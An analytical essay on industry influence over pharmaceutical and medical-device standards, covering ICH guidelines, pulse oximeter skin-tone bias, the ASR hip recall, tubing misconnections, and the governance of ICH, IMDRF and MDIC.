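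*Global harmonization through public-private partnership* (Dagron, 2012) treats E1 as a political choice inside a technical document. Scientists knew that some side effects appear only after six months, but ICH accepted less information before approval, which put more pressure on national regulators to spot dangerous drugs quickly once they were on sale. No calculation can settle how much unknown risk is worth accepting to get a drug earlier. To bring the 3% in the table down to 0.3%, a company would need to treat 1,000 patients for a year, and patients who needed the drug might have to wait for it.

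The experts at least made this choice openly. The arithmetic is simple, so they must have known roughly what they were giving up, and anyone who read the guideline could work it out.

It is harder to say whether E1 lowered the standard. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* gives the earlier norm for trials of drugs for chronic conditions as 12 months in America and six months in the other regions. A long trial with few patients, though, could easily miss more than a shorter one with many. Abraham (2007), in *Drug Trials and Evidence Bases in International Regulatory Context*, complains that the international standards for good evidence don't themselves rest on robust evidence. But he also cites a report that ICH's working group received on how many patients a safety assessment requires, so the experts probably had some analysis to go on.

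Once ICH has made such a choice, a single country will struggle to reverse it. In 2010 the French drug agency estimated that Mediator, a diabetes drug that people also took to lose weight, had killed 500 to 2,000 patients over 30 years. French health authorities promised stricter criteria for approving drugs. Dagron questioned whether they could still set those criteria on their own, since companies prepare their applications to fit ICH's guidelines.

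### Replacing the two-year mouse study

Testing drugs for cancer risk is the critics' best case. By the late 1970s, regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan already shared the standard of testing a drug in both rats and mice over most of the animals' lives. Because there was little left to harmonise, Abraham and Ballinger (2012) conclude in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* that ICH wanted to lower the standard. Their account draws on 53 interviews with regulators, company scientists and others.

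Drug companies and European regulators proposed dropping the long mouse study because they thought tumours in mice were a poor guide to the risk in people. The FDA refused, arguing that drugs which cause cancer in more than one species are the most dangerous to humans and can only be found by testing in more than one species. In 1997 the two sides compromised on the S1B guideline, which let companies replace the long mouse study with a six-month test in genetically engineered mice. These mice have an added cancer gene or lack a gene that suppresses tumours, so a drug that causes cancer should produce tumours in them sooner.

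ICH adopted the standard before anyone had validated the new tests for this purpose, as its experts acknowledged. It reversed this order with the later prospective rat study. The validation programme for the new tests cost 35 million dollars and involved 55 laboratories, and thirty companies provided most of the money. Regulators and academics advised some of the programme's subcommittees, but all nine members of the steering committee came from industry. The programme didn't consult the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, and one company executive justified this by calling the agency political.

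The programme tested 21 compounds, six of which cause cancer in humans. In 32 tests of those six, the engineered mice correctly identified the carcinogen in 17 (53%), missed it in nine and gave an unclear result in six. They did much better with the other 15 compounds, correctly clearing 82% of those that cause cancer in rodents but not in people, and all of those that cause it in neither.

Abraham and Ballinger regard the choice of compounds as a sign of bias, because companies worried more about false alarms than about missed carcinogens. A former senior FDA scientist told them that regulators would have picked different compounds but went along with the industry's selection. But a validation needs many harmless compounds, because a test that raises false alarms can deprive patients of a useful drug. The FDA criticised the kidney-marker studies for having too few of them. The weakness of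 the industry's selection was that it included only six carcinogens, too few to support a claim that the test would protect the public.

The 53% also has to be put in context, because companies had to run a long rat study alongside the mouse test. The relevant comparison is between how many carcinogens those two tests would miss together and how many the old pair of long studies would miss. Scientists at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences found that the engineered mice on their own missed significantly more known or probable human carcinogens than the old pair did, though adding a rat study improved the results. The British government's expert committee on carcinogenicity nevertheless concluded that none of the new tests was a suitable replacement for the long mouse study, but the FDA and EMA accepted them.

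The companies' later choices are more damaging than the validation. The guideline let them choose among several types of engineered mouse. One type, used mainly for drugs applied to the skin, gave positive results for 60% of the drugs submitted to the FDA, often when the rat study was negative. Companies largely stopped choosing it and preferred a mouse lacking the tumour-suppressor gene p53, which gave negative results for 16 of 17 drugs at the FDA and all five at EMA. Most of those 16 drugs had tested positive both in rats and in the standard tests for genetic damage, so other warning signs remained. But companies could use a negative result in mice to cast doubt on a positive one in rats.

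Companies had good commercial reasons to favour the shorter test. It saved about $750,000 per drug, and finishing earlier could give a bestselling drug another year of sales under patent, worth perhaps a billion dollars. One company pathologist told Abraham and Ballinger that such savings might matter less than "getting the type of results you want".

By the mid-2000s, the FDA and EMA had noticed how rarely the p53 test was positive, and recommended 25 animals of each sex per dose instead of 15. Abraham and Ballinger see this as regulators rescuing their reputations after a period of capture. They reject the idea that regulators were just learning about a new test, because there had already been plenty of warning during validation. Their argument is persuasive about the delay, but less so about the original decision, which the FDA had resisted.

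The approach also outlasted what has been described as a scientific crisis. According to *Rationale and Roadmap for Developing Panels of Hotspot Cancer Driver Gene Mutations*, companies have most often met the FDA's requirement over the past two decades with a two-year rat study and a six-month study in genetically engineered mice. Its continued use might mean that the test improved, or only that companies and regulators got used to it.

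ICH also reduced cancer testing by requiring it for fewer drugs. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* shows that the United States used to require rodent cancer studies for medicines that people would take for three months or longer, while the ICH threshold is six months.

Later data supported some of ICH's reductions in testing. In the prospective rat study, Bourcier and colleagues found a group of drugs for which regulators could reasonably do without two years of testing in rats. That evidence came more than 20 years after S1B and concerned a different animal, so it can't show that the experts were right to drop the mouse study in 1997.

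### Stricter rules and who paid for them

ICH added requirements as well as reducing them. Its Q7 guideline of 2000 set detailed rules for making the active ingredients of medicines, from storeroom temperatures to the paperwork for each step of production. Q3A, on impurities, and Q3C, on leftover solvents, also tightened the requirements on manufacturers. ICH wrote these two guidelines for new drugs, but European authorities extended them to generics, the cheaper copies that other companies sell after a patent expires. The E6 guideline on good clinical practice (1996) introduced heavy monitoring and record-keeping requirements for clinical trials.

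Berman traced who gained and who lost from the manufacturing and clinical-practice rules. Large companies could spread the cost over more sales, and those that exported also got easier access to foreign markets. Small firms making generics for their own country often couldn't afford new buildings and equipment. In Romania, where local firms had supplied about 80% of the medicines people used, some closed after the country adopted the EU's version of the manufacturing rules. Berman's account of Romania relies on fieldwork by Reed, who also found that ICH guidelines had improved how Czech and Romanian regulators reviewed drugs. India shut down state-owned vaccine makers that had supplied most of its national immunisation programme. But some large Indian generic companies learned to meet the rules and expanded abroad.

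Poorer countries had no vote on the ICH guidelines. In 1999, ICH set up a group through which regional organisations could learn about the guidelines but not take part in decisions, and other regulators could not become full members until the 2015 reform. Many of these countries adopted the guidelines anyway. International aid programmes often bought only medicines that met ICH-level standards, so a manufacturer in Nepal could lose its main customers even if Nepal's government had not changed its rules.

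Officials at the World Health Organization considered some of the requirements unnecessarily high for generics and feared that patients would lose access to essential medicines. Berman looked for evidence of lost access and found none. Other suppliers may have filled the gap when local factories closed. A list of bankrupt companies also doesn't show how better manufacturing rules protect people from contaminated or useless medicines.

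Academic researchers also had to follow the rules for clinical trials, although ICH had written them for companies seeking approval for new drugs. A 2001 EU directive made good clinical practice a legal requirement. Europe's largest independent cancer research network started 38 new trials that year, 19 in 2004 and seven in 2005. Its costs per trial rose by 85%. Berman attributes the fall to the directive, which is plausible given how many researchers complained about it. But the figures have no comparison group, and the directive was a legal framework for trials in general, so the fall can't all be attributed to ICH's text.

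The same guideline was looser than other international texts on enrolling people who can't give consent, such as children or patients with severe dementia, in trials that won't benefit them. Dagron notes that E6 allows this under certain conditions if the foreseeable risks are "low", whereas European rules on human rights in medicine require them to be "minimal", meaning at most a very slight and temporary effect on health. The World Health Organization's guidelines appear to rule out such trials altogether. A company could therefore face more paperwork under E6 and still have more freedom over whom to enrol.

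Some of this fits the theory that large firms want tests to be easy to pass and expensive for their rivals. ICH shortened animal studies that its industry members had to pay for, while its manufacturing rules burdened firms outside the organisation most. Berman cites Carpenter's history of the FDA, which describes large brand-name companies supporting the international spread of manufacturing rules from the 1970s, partly to raise generic competitors' costs. This predates ICH and doesn't explain why ICH's experts wrote Q7 as they did. Record-keeping in clinical trials also fits the theory less well, because ICH's own members run many of the trials and pay for much of the paperwork.

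### Whether this was capture

The ICH cases meet Carpenter and Moss's three-part test only in part:

| Change | Clear public interest | Shift away from it | Industry deliberately caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered mice replace the long mouse study | Yes, to find drugs that cause cancer in people | Probably, at least for some years | Partly shown |
| Nine months in non-rodents instead of twelve | Yes, to find damage from long-term use | Disputed by the experts themselves | Not shown |
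| 1,500 patients, with 100 treated for a year | Only in general terms | Not shown | Not shown |
| Stricter manufacturing rules | Yes, to ensure medicines are of good quality | Not shown | Not shown for ICH |

The case of the mouse study comes closest to capture. Companies proposed dropping the study, ran the validation of its replacement, and then mostly chose the version that rarely gave positive results. Abraham and Ballinger call this capture, but they use an older theory in which an agency drifts towards the industry's interests, which doesn't require proof of intent. Under the stricter definition, the companies' wish for a cheaper test with fewer false positives isn't enough to show capture, because patients could also have benefited from such a test. The evidence that companies avoided tests likely to produce unfavourable results is stronger, though it concerns how they used the guideline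 more than how ICH came to write it.

Regulators also had their own reasons for loosening the rules. European and Japanese officials had wanted to drop the second species too. Abraham (2004) argues in *Pharmaceuticals, the state and the global harmonisation process* that governments had come to see their main task as keeping their drug industries competitive. In 1997 Congress told the FDA to promote public health through prompt reviews, while still requiring it to protect the public. If elected governments wanted faster approvals, some of the loosening may have been public policy, even though companies welcomed it.

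When Dagron examined ICH's procedures, the public had no access to the working groups' discussions or internal documents, so outsiders cannot tell who argued for which number in S4 and E1. ICH had no code of conduct for its experts, who were expected under its founding documents to "reflect the views and policies of the co-sponsor they represent". The companies' scientists were therefore there to represent their companies' views, though the regulators may still have arrived at the nine-month figure independently.

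## Devices that met their standards and still failed patients

Medical devices leave better evidence of harm than an animal study that stopped three months early, which is almost impossible to link to a patient's injury. A hospital can check an instrument's reading against a blood test, and surgeons keep records of the failed implants they replace. Such evidence has revealed harm from pulse oximeters, metal hip joints and the connectors on medical tubing, all of which had technical standards. Sometimes it also helps to show whether a company pushed for a weak standard or people neglected to improve it.

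### How companies test a pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the tissue. Haemoglobin absorbs the two in different proportions depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, so the device can convert the ratio into a percentage. Skin pigment also absorbs light and can distort the result. The definitive measurement requires a blood sample from an artery.

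The first commercial pulse oximeter dates to 1982, according to *ISO/IEC Oximeters Joint Working Group*, a set of slides by Weininger and Kopotic, who co-chair the group that writes the international standard. In 1992, ASTM published a standard and the FDA issued its first guidance. The current international standard, ISO 80601-2-61, first appeared in 2011.

To test an oximeter's accuracy, researchers give healthy volunteers air with less and less oxygen until their blood saturation falls to about 70%. They take blood samples along the way and compare each one with the reading on the device. They then combine all the errors into a single figure, the accuracy root mean square:

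$$A_{rms} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{reading}_i - \text{blood test}_i)^2}$$

The FDA has explained that an accuracy figure of 2 to 3% for a pulse oximeter generally means that about two thirds of readings were within 2 or 3 percentage points of the blood test and about 95% were within 4 to 6 points. The ISO standard allowed a figure of up to 4% and the FDA up to 3%, according to *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults*.

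The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), recommended the ISO test with at least ten volunteers and 200 pairs of measurements. It allowed an error of 3.5% for ear clips and for sensors that use reflected light. It also recommended that at least two volunteers, or 15% of the group if that was more, have dark skin, which the ISO standard did not require. But two people are too few to distinguish the effect of skin colour from ordinary differences between individuals.

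Suppose a company tests ten volunteers, two of them with dark skin, and takes 20 readings from each. For the eight with light skin, every reading is off by 2 points, half of them too high and half too low. For the two with dark skin, every reading is 5 points too high. The pooled figure is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{160 \times 2^2 + 40 \times 5^2}{200}} \approx 2.9$$

The pulse oximeter passes the FDA's 3% limit, yet it would show 93% for a dark-skinned patient whose true oxygen saturation was 88%. A device could pass the 4% limit even if it read 8 points too high for the two dark-skinned volunteers.

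In this example, calculating a separate figure for each skin colour would reveal the problem. It can be harder to detect in real oximeters, because many read too low when saturation is high and too high when it is low. If darker skin raises every reading, the error shrinks at the top of the range and grows at the bottom, where it is more dangerous. Squaring the errors discards their direction, so the smaller errors at the top can offset the larger ones at the bottom.

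### The missed cases of low oxygen

In December 2020, researchers in Michigan published a comparison of oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. They looked at samples for which the oximeter had shown a fairly reassuring 92 to 96%, and counted how often the true saturation was below 88%:

| Patients | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, January to July 2020 | 11.7% | 3.6% |
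| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014 to 2015 | 17.0% | 6.2% |

The devices therefore missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. In the Michigan group, the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation.

The comparison had weaknesses. It used race as a stand-in for skin colour, and it included only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood test, who may not be typical. Other researchers found that patients with low oxygen that the oximeter had missed had more organ failure afterwards and were more likely to die in hospital. That doesn't prove the oximeters caused the deaths, since oxygen may be harder to measure in very ill patients. But a doctor who sees a reading of 94% has less reason to give oxygen.

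A later English study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), measured skin colour directly. It tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had lent to covid patients at home, checking about 11,000 readings from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units against blood tests. For the same true oxygen saturation, the readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

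This small difference matters because the home scheme told patients to seek medical help at 94% or below, and a slight shift pushes many readings over that line. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 1.2 to 26.9% of cases for patients with light skin and 7.6 to 62.2% for patients with dark skin, depending on the model. The standard's measure of accuracy showed no consistent pattern by skin tone, so a company could have followed the test carefully and never found the problem.

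Dark-skinned patients also had fewer false alarms because their readings tended to be higher. The patients in the study were much sicker than people monitoring themselves at home, and poor circulation increases the effect of skin colour, so the rates at home may have been lower.

### Fifteen years of warnings

Both the standards committee and the FDA had warning of the problem. Clinicians had reported false readings in people with dark skin since the 1990s, according to Sleep Review, and these reports eventually led to the FDA's two-volunteer rule of 2013. In 2005, a laboratory study measured the effect of skin pigmentation at low saturations. The FDA put the rule into force eight years later, nearly six years after publishing a draft of the guidance.

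The FDA's guidance that at least 15% of volunteers have dark skin was also open to interpretation. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* tested each device on at least ten people. All 11 tests met the 15% minimum when researchers judged skin colour by eye, but nine fell short when they measured it with an instrument. A manufacturer could satisfy the guidance in good faith with volunteers whose skin was not very dark.

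Reports of harm provided little further warning. In slides for an advisory panel, the FDA listed only a handful of reports of inaccurate readings that mentioned skin pigmentation. One would expect few such reports even if the problem were common. A nurse notices when an oximeter goes blank, but if it shows 94% for a patient whose oxygen saturation is 87%, nobody has reason to file a report unless a blood test reveals the error.

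After the Michigan study, the FDA issued a safety warning in February 2021, began two clinical studies with universities in 2022, and consulted advisory panels in November 2022 and February 2024. In January 2025, it proposed a much stricter test in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. The ISO committee was working on its own revision at the same time. That work began in February 2022, according to *Medical electrical equipment*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The new edition came out in April 2026.

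| | ISO, 2017 edition | FDA, 2013 | FDA draft, 2025 | ISO, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10 | 10 or more | 150 or more | More than before (24 in the draft) |
| Skin colour | No requirement | At least two dark-skinned, or 15% | At least a quarter in each of three groups | Equal contributions across the range |
| Pooled error | Up to 4% | Usually up to 3% | Below 3%, with statistical confidence | Lower limit than before |
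| Difference in bias by skin colour | Not tested | Not tested | Below 1.5 points, or 3.5 at low saturations | Companies must measure it |

ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) lists these changes in its foreword. The figure of 24 volunteers comes from a manufacturers' association describing the draft.

The committee finished its revision before the FDA, whose 2025 text is still a draft nearly six years after the Michigan study. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the oximeter guidance as "under construction", outside both the agency's priority lists. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it has since moved up to the second-tier list for fiscal 2027, which covers documents the FDA will publish if it has the resources.

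Even the draft may be too lenient. Martin and colleagues point out that its limit of 1.5 points is at the upper end of the differences they found, which were enough to produce very unequal rates of missed cases. The worst of their five models might well fail the FDA's test, because a company would have to show with statistical confidence that its device stayed below the limit. But a model with a smaller difference could pass and still miss low oxygen more often in dark-skinned patients.

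### What manufacturers asked for

In comments on the FDA draft, the device manufacturers' trade associations AdvaMed and MDMA and the large manufacturer Medtronic all wanted the agency to follow the revised ISO standard (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders*). MDMA also asked the FDA to withdraw the draft altogether, and both associations called the figure of 150 volunteers arbitrary.

Some of the associations' arguments were reasonable. Different tests for different markets cost money without necessarily making anyone safer. The associations also said commercial laboratories couldn't run enough studies of that size, which might cause shortages, especially of devices for newborns. AdvaMed warned that makers of cheap oximeters might avoid the FDA by selling them as "wellness" products. Consumers can already buy such devices, whose accuracy varies widely.

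The complaint about sample size is weaker, because the number needed depends on what a company has to prove. Suppose that a device's average error differs from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, even among people with the same skin colour. If a company divides 24 volunteers equally into three skin-colour groups, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is

$$1.96 \times 1.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{8}} \approx 1.5$$

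That margin is as large as the difference the FDA wants to rule out, so the study would usually fail to prove that a device is unbiased even when it is. With 150 volunteers, 50 in each group, the margin falls to about 0.6 points. The 1.5-point standard deviation is invented, and MDMA was entitled to ask the FDA for a fuller justification. But a much smaller study would probably need a looser limit or a weaker standard of proof.

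The American Medical Association wanted the FDA to require more, including clear accuracy benchmarks and warning labels on oximeters known to perform worse on some skin tones, while manufacturers wanted it to require less. The FDA received more than 50 comments, but they don't establish that the manufacturers' objections caused the delay. The agency has many other documents to finish, and it took almost as long to complete the 2013 guidance.

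There is less evidence about the original ten-person test. The co-chairs' slides name the committees responsible but include no member list or minutes. They carry an FDA disclaimer and the slogan of the agency's engineering laboratories, so the regulator evidently helped run the group. MDMA also says that the FDA and industry both took part in the revision. Without records of earlier meetings, outsiders cannot tell whether a company ever argued against testing more dark-skinned volunteers.

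Capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense is therefore unproven. Complete ignorance is also a poor explanation, since published research and FDA guidance had identified skin colour as a problem. Inertia best explains the record up to 2020. The people in charge knew about the effect, probably thought it too small to matter, and kept a test that couldn't have shown them if they were wrong. After 2020, manufacturers openly pressed for a smaller test than the FDA proposed, though they also supported an ISO revision stricter than the old standard.

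### Metal hips at the wrong angle

An artificial hip has a ball at the top of the thigh bone that turns in a cup fixed to the pelvis. The cup usually has a plastic lining, which slowly wears away. In the early 2000s, surgeons hoped that hips with a metal ball and metal cup would last longer in young, active patients.

Manufacturers test hip implants for wear in a simulator. Under ISO 14242, first published in 2002, a machine bends and loads the joint as walking would, normally for five million cycles, or about five years of use for a typical patient. The technician sets the cup at a fixed angle that corresponds to good placement in the body, and the joint moves smoothly in clean fluid. Large metal joints generally wore very little in these conditions.

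Surgeons can't place the cup of every metal-on-metal hip implant at the intended angle. If a cup sits too steeply, the ball presses on its rim, the film of fluid between the two surfaces breaks down, and the metal grinds, shedding particles that can destroy muscle and bone around the joint. The ASR hip, which the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy launched in 2003, was especially vulnerable because its cup was shallower than most, so the contact area lay closer to the rim.

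Registries, which record every hip operation and every replacement of a failed joint, revealed failures that simulator tests had missed. Australia's registry found unusually high failure rates for the ASR in 2007, and DePuy stopped selling it there in December 2009. In August 2010 it recalled the device worldwide, after about 93,000 patients had received one. By then, data from the registry for England and Wales showed that surgeons had replaced about 12% of ASR resurfacing implants, which cap the thigh bone, and 13% of full ASR hips within five years. Britain's benchmark for an acceptable hip was a replacement rate of no more than 10% in ten years.

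In 2018, eight years after the recall and 15 after the launch, ISO added a part to the standard that covers steep cups and loading on the rim. But the FDA's review was also a weak safeguard, not just the simulator. The agency had cleared the full ASR hip in 2005 without a clinical trial, because DePuy argued that it was substantially equivalent to hips already on sale. A trial or a gradual launch with close follow-up might have caught the problem even with the old wear test.

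Company documents shown at a 2013 trial in Los Angeles revealed that surgeons had warned DePuy about the ASR hip's design before the recall, and that an internal analysis in 2011 estimated that nearly 40% of the hips would fail within five years. The documents are good evidence that DePuy was slow to act on bad news about its own product. They offer little evidence about why the ISO committee chose a single cup angle, a decision it made before the ASR went on sale.

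The committee could plausibly have made that choice innocently, by carrying over to a new material an assumption from joints with plastic linings. Engineers had developed simulators largely for those joints, where a steep cup makes much less difference to wear. ISO doesn't publish the minutes that would show whether a manufacturer knew better at the time and kept quiet.

### Tubes that fit where they shouldn't

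The oximeter and hip standards each left out a dangerous condition, but the standard for medical tubing created a danger by making too many devices compatible. For decades, syringes, drips, feeding tubes, spinal needles and even blood-pressure cuffs used the same small tapered connector, the Luer fitting, so a tired nurse could connect a bag of liquid food to a vein.

By 1972 doctors had described such a mistake, in which milk was infused into a vein. In 2006 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted nine misconnections in its database of serious incidents, eight of them fatal. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number was certainly higher. The same connector also allowed doctors to inject intravenous drugs into the spine. In 2001 an 18-year-old in Nottingham died after receiving the cancer drug vincristine that way.

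Warning labels and training help only if people notice them. A better solution is to give each use its own connector, so that a feeding tube can't fit a drip. An American standards organisation recommended this for feeding tubes in 1996, and a European committee proposed restricting Luer fittings in 2000. The general part of the international standard, ISO 80369, came out in 2010. The parts that define the new feeding and spinal connectors followed in 2016, 44 years after the published case of the milk infusion.

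Some of that time went on legitimate engineering, because the committee had to design several new connectors and check that none would fit another, even if the plastic was soft or the user forced it. Switching to the new connectors was harder still. A hospital that bought the new feeding tubes before its suppliers sold matching syringes and pumps would have been unable to feed patients safely, and each manufacturer had little reason to sell a tube that fitted nobody else's equipment. In September 2018, the FDA was still urging hospitals to switch to the new feeding connectors, and in January 2024 NHS England gave its hospitals another year to finish changing their spinal equipment.

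There is also direct evidence of industry pressure. In 2008 California passed a law banning feeding tubes that fit intravenous lines, effective in 2011. The New York Times reported in 2010 that the manufacturers' trade association had successfully lobbied in 2009 to postpone the ban to 2013 and 2014. Companies could fairly argue that they needed an international design first, since a separate Californian connector might have caused new mix-ups. But the delay also spared them the cost of redesigning their products and left patients exposed to a well-understood fault.

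This case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than the oximeter or the hip, because deliberate lobbying brought about a postponement that worked against a clear public interest. But the lobbying concerned a state deadline rather than the text of the standard. Manufacturers also later formed an association to coordinate the change to the new feeding connector. The problem probably went unfixed for most of the 44 years because no hospital, company or regulator could fix it alone, and none took charge.

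### A connector that worked

Pacemakers had the opposite problem, since parts that should have fit together often didn't. A pacemaker has a battery-powered generator under the skin and one or more wires, called leads, that run to the heart. When the battery runs down after several years, a surgeon replaces the generator and, if possible, keeps the leads, because pulling old leads out can tear the heart. In the early 1980s, manufacturers used leads with different diameters and plugs. A surgeon changing brands, or whose supplier had changed its design, might need an adapter, which was bulky and could fail.

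Engineers from competing manufacturers agreed on a shared plug for pacemaker leads and published it as a voluntary standard in 1986. ISO adopted an international version, called IS-1, in 1992. It specifies the dimensions of the plug and socket and how to test the seal that keeps body fluids out of the electrical contacts. Surgeons could then attach one company's generator to another company's lead, and IS-1 became the usual pacemaker connector worldwide.

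Manufacturers may have had mixed feelings about a shared plug. It let a company compete for patients who already had a rival's leads, and let rivals do the same. The largest firm had the most to lose because it had the most patients. But all the manufacturers benefited from avoiding a mess of adapters, and the surgeons who chose which brands to buy were unlikely to tolerate incompatible plugs for long.

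The committee's problem was also easy to check. Anyone with a gauge can measure a plug, and if it doesn't fit, the surgeon finds out during the operation and can stop buying it. By contrast, an oximeter that reads 3 points too high looks the same as one that works, and the patient it harms had no say in choosing it.

The IS-1 connector standard did not make leads reliable. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads, which connect the heart to an implanted defibrillator, after finding that their wires could fracture. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them. Their standard connectors fitted, but the wires broke elsewhere in the lead.

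## Who sits on health standards bodies and who pays

Outsiders can often find out who belongs to a standards body and who funds it, but they can't read the minutes that might explain why the hip standard tested a single cup angle. Membership and funding records show which companies had access to a regulator, but not how they used it. A manufacturer's engineer might have argued for a harder test, argued against one or said very little.

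The obvious way to test industry's influence on a joint body would be to remove industry and see whether the body's standards change. Device regulators came close to doing this in 2012, when they replaced a body that had industry members with one that didn't. Drug regulators reformed ICH in 2015 but kept its industry members.

### Two reforms

ICH had no legal status of its own until 2015. The drug industry's global federation, IFPMA, housed the secretariat at its Geneva headquarters and signed contracts on ICH's behalf, according to PharmTech (2015).

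On 23 October 2015, ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law. One aim of the reform, according to slides on the Pan American Health Organization's website, was a funding model that would depend less on industry. The reform also confirmed ICH's existing practice that regulators could adopt a guideline without industry's agreement. According to PharmTech, members still intended to reach decisions by consensus as far as possible.

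The membership changed more. Brazil and South Korea became the first new regulatory members in 2016, and an association of biotechnology companies joined at the same meeting, according to Swissmedic's *ICH Assembly in Osaka, Japan, 5 to 10 November 2016* (2016). Swissmedic's *ICH Assembly in Kobe, Japan, 2 to 7 June 2018* (2018) reports that the regulators of China, Singapore and South Korea gained seats on the Management Committee in 2018, as did the biotechnology association and IGBA, which represents makers of generics. Generic companies had paid much of the cost of ICH's manufacturing rules while they were outside the organisation, so their seat may matter more than the voting rules. Regulators also hold the senior posts. The four people elected in November 2025 to chair and vice-chair the Assembly and the Management Committee came from the Swiss, Canadian, Japanese and American authorities,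 according to Swissmedic.

The Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF) began in 1992. Its steering committee included trade associations for makers of medical imaging equipment, according to HealthExec's *GHTF disbands, new org to exclude industry*. In 2011 the device regulators announced that they would replace it with a forum of their own. They promised that industry's advice would "continue to be vital", but the trade associations neither expected nor welcomed the change, as MPO's *Members Only* (2011) reports. Drug companies took their reform much better. An IFPMA press release (2015) described the ICH changes as strengthening the organisation. Companies seem to mind losing seats more than losing votes, though the drug companies had little voting power left to lose.

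The new body, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), put only officials on its management committee. Its working groups could draw on experts from industry, universities, the health professions and patients' groups, according to its founding statement (IMDRF, 2011).

| | ICH since 2015 | IMDRF |
|---|---|---|
| Industry on the governing bodies | Yes | No |
| Who adopts the final text | Regulators | Regulators |
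| Industry in the drafting | Associations appoint experts to working groups | Working groups may invite experts |
| Formal agreement from industry before consultation | Yes, at step 2a | No |

The regulators wanted to work faster. *IMDRF Asks for Industry Input on Device Harmonization*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, explains that they would still consult companies but didn't want to be "bogged down in lengthy negotiations" over wording. This fits Simcoe's model, in which committees slow down when members can hold out for something better.

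Nobody seems to have measured whether it worked. IMDRF first met in early 2012, and by June 2013 it had finished consulting on several documents, according to *What about the Successor Organisation (IMDRF) of the GHTF?*. That is quick, but the documents included a standard table of contents for applications and training requirements for auditors, which companies have little reason to resist. GHTF had said it would move from building a general model of regulation towards operational guidance, so the two bodies were doing different work. Brazil and China also helped found IMDRF but not GHTF.

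The evidence on strictness is no better. IMDRF took over GHTF's guidelines and planned to revise them gradually, so it began with texts that industry had helped to write. A researcher could compare the old and revised versions clause by clause. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about laboratory tests, because ISO and IEC committees, where manufacturers still sit, write detailed specifications such as the ten-volunteer oximeter test.

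ICH's reform is equally hard to evaluate. The study that tested predictions about rat cancer studies was much more rigorous than the process behind the 1997 mouse rule, but ICH launched it in 2013, two years before the reform.

### The Medical Device Innovation Consortium

While the FDA was helping to set up a forum abroad that had no industry members, it joined a US consortium with many of them, the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), which began in 2012. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said MDIC might help industry bring safe and effective devices to market "more quickly and at a lower cost", ODT reported.

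Shuren also started the consortium, with a former Medtronic executive, according to *He Regulated Medical Devices. His Wife Represented Their Makers*, a New York Times investigation (Jewett, 2024). He needed a waiver from ethics rules that bar federal officials from the boards of non-profits. Most of the directors were device executives, and many of the staff had worked for the industry's lobbying organisations. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Medical Device Innovation Consortium* list Shuren as a director in at least six years between 2013 and 2023. In the first two of those years he was also vice-chair of the membership committee, so he presumably helped to recruit device companies as members while regulating them.

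Manufacturers pay MDIC dues that depend on their American sales, while government agencies and patients' groups pay nothing, according to MDIC's *Membership*. MDIC's revenue grew from $0.8 million in 2013 to $28.2 million in 2024. In 2024 it spent $18.9 million of federal money, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 359249* (2025), about two thirds of its total spending of $28.1 million. The only federal programme in the audit is FDA research. MDIC's spending of federal money fell to $9.2 million in 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 404910* (2026).

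In 2024 the regulator provided most of the consortium's funding, though by Jewett's account the regulated firms had held most of the board seats. This doesn't look like companies buying influence with donations, but it gave device executives a say in how a public agency's research money was spent, which may be worth more to them than the dues cost.

Most of the money has gone to a system for finding dangerous devices after they go on sale. In 2012 Congress told the FDA to look for harm actively, by searching hospital records and insurance claims, because reports from manufacturers and doctors miss so much of it. The FDA gave MDIC a grant in 2016 to set up a coordinating centre, NEST. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024) that by early 2024 nineteen health systems and other organisations were contributing data, and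 that NEST had a secure system for analysing the data and had funded 21 pilot projects. One pilot examined whether such records could be used to study failures in pacemaker and defibrillator leads, the kind of fault that ended sales of Sprint Fidelis.

The surveillance had not started 12 years after Congress asked for it. The FDA planned to begin with two kinds of device by December 2024. It wanted data from at least two partners, but by April the centre had signed up only one of the 14 it had approached.

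Critics told Jewett that putting NEST in the consortium was like asking a fox to guard a henhouse. In 2017 its governing committee included four trade association nominees, from Johnson & Johnson, GE Healthcare, LabCorp and The Foundry, alongside members from the FDA, universities, insurers and patients' groups, according to NESTcc (2017). A vice-president of Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made the ASR hip, now chairs the committee (NESTcc website).

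GAO attributes the delay to gaps in data and funding. Hospitals and insurers generally don't record which device a patient received, and the FDA has no power to make them. The system would also cost about $8 million a year, of which the FDA had set aside $5 million. GAO's explanation doesn't depend on companies having slowed the system down, though those with something to hide might well be happy with the delay.

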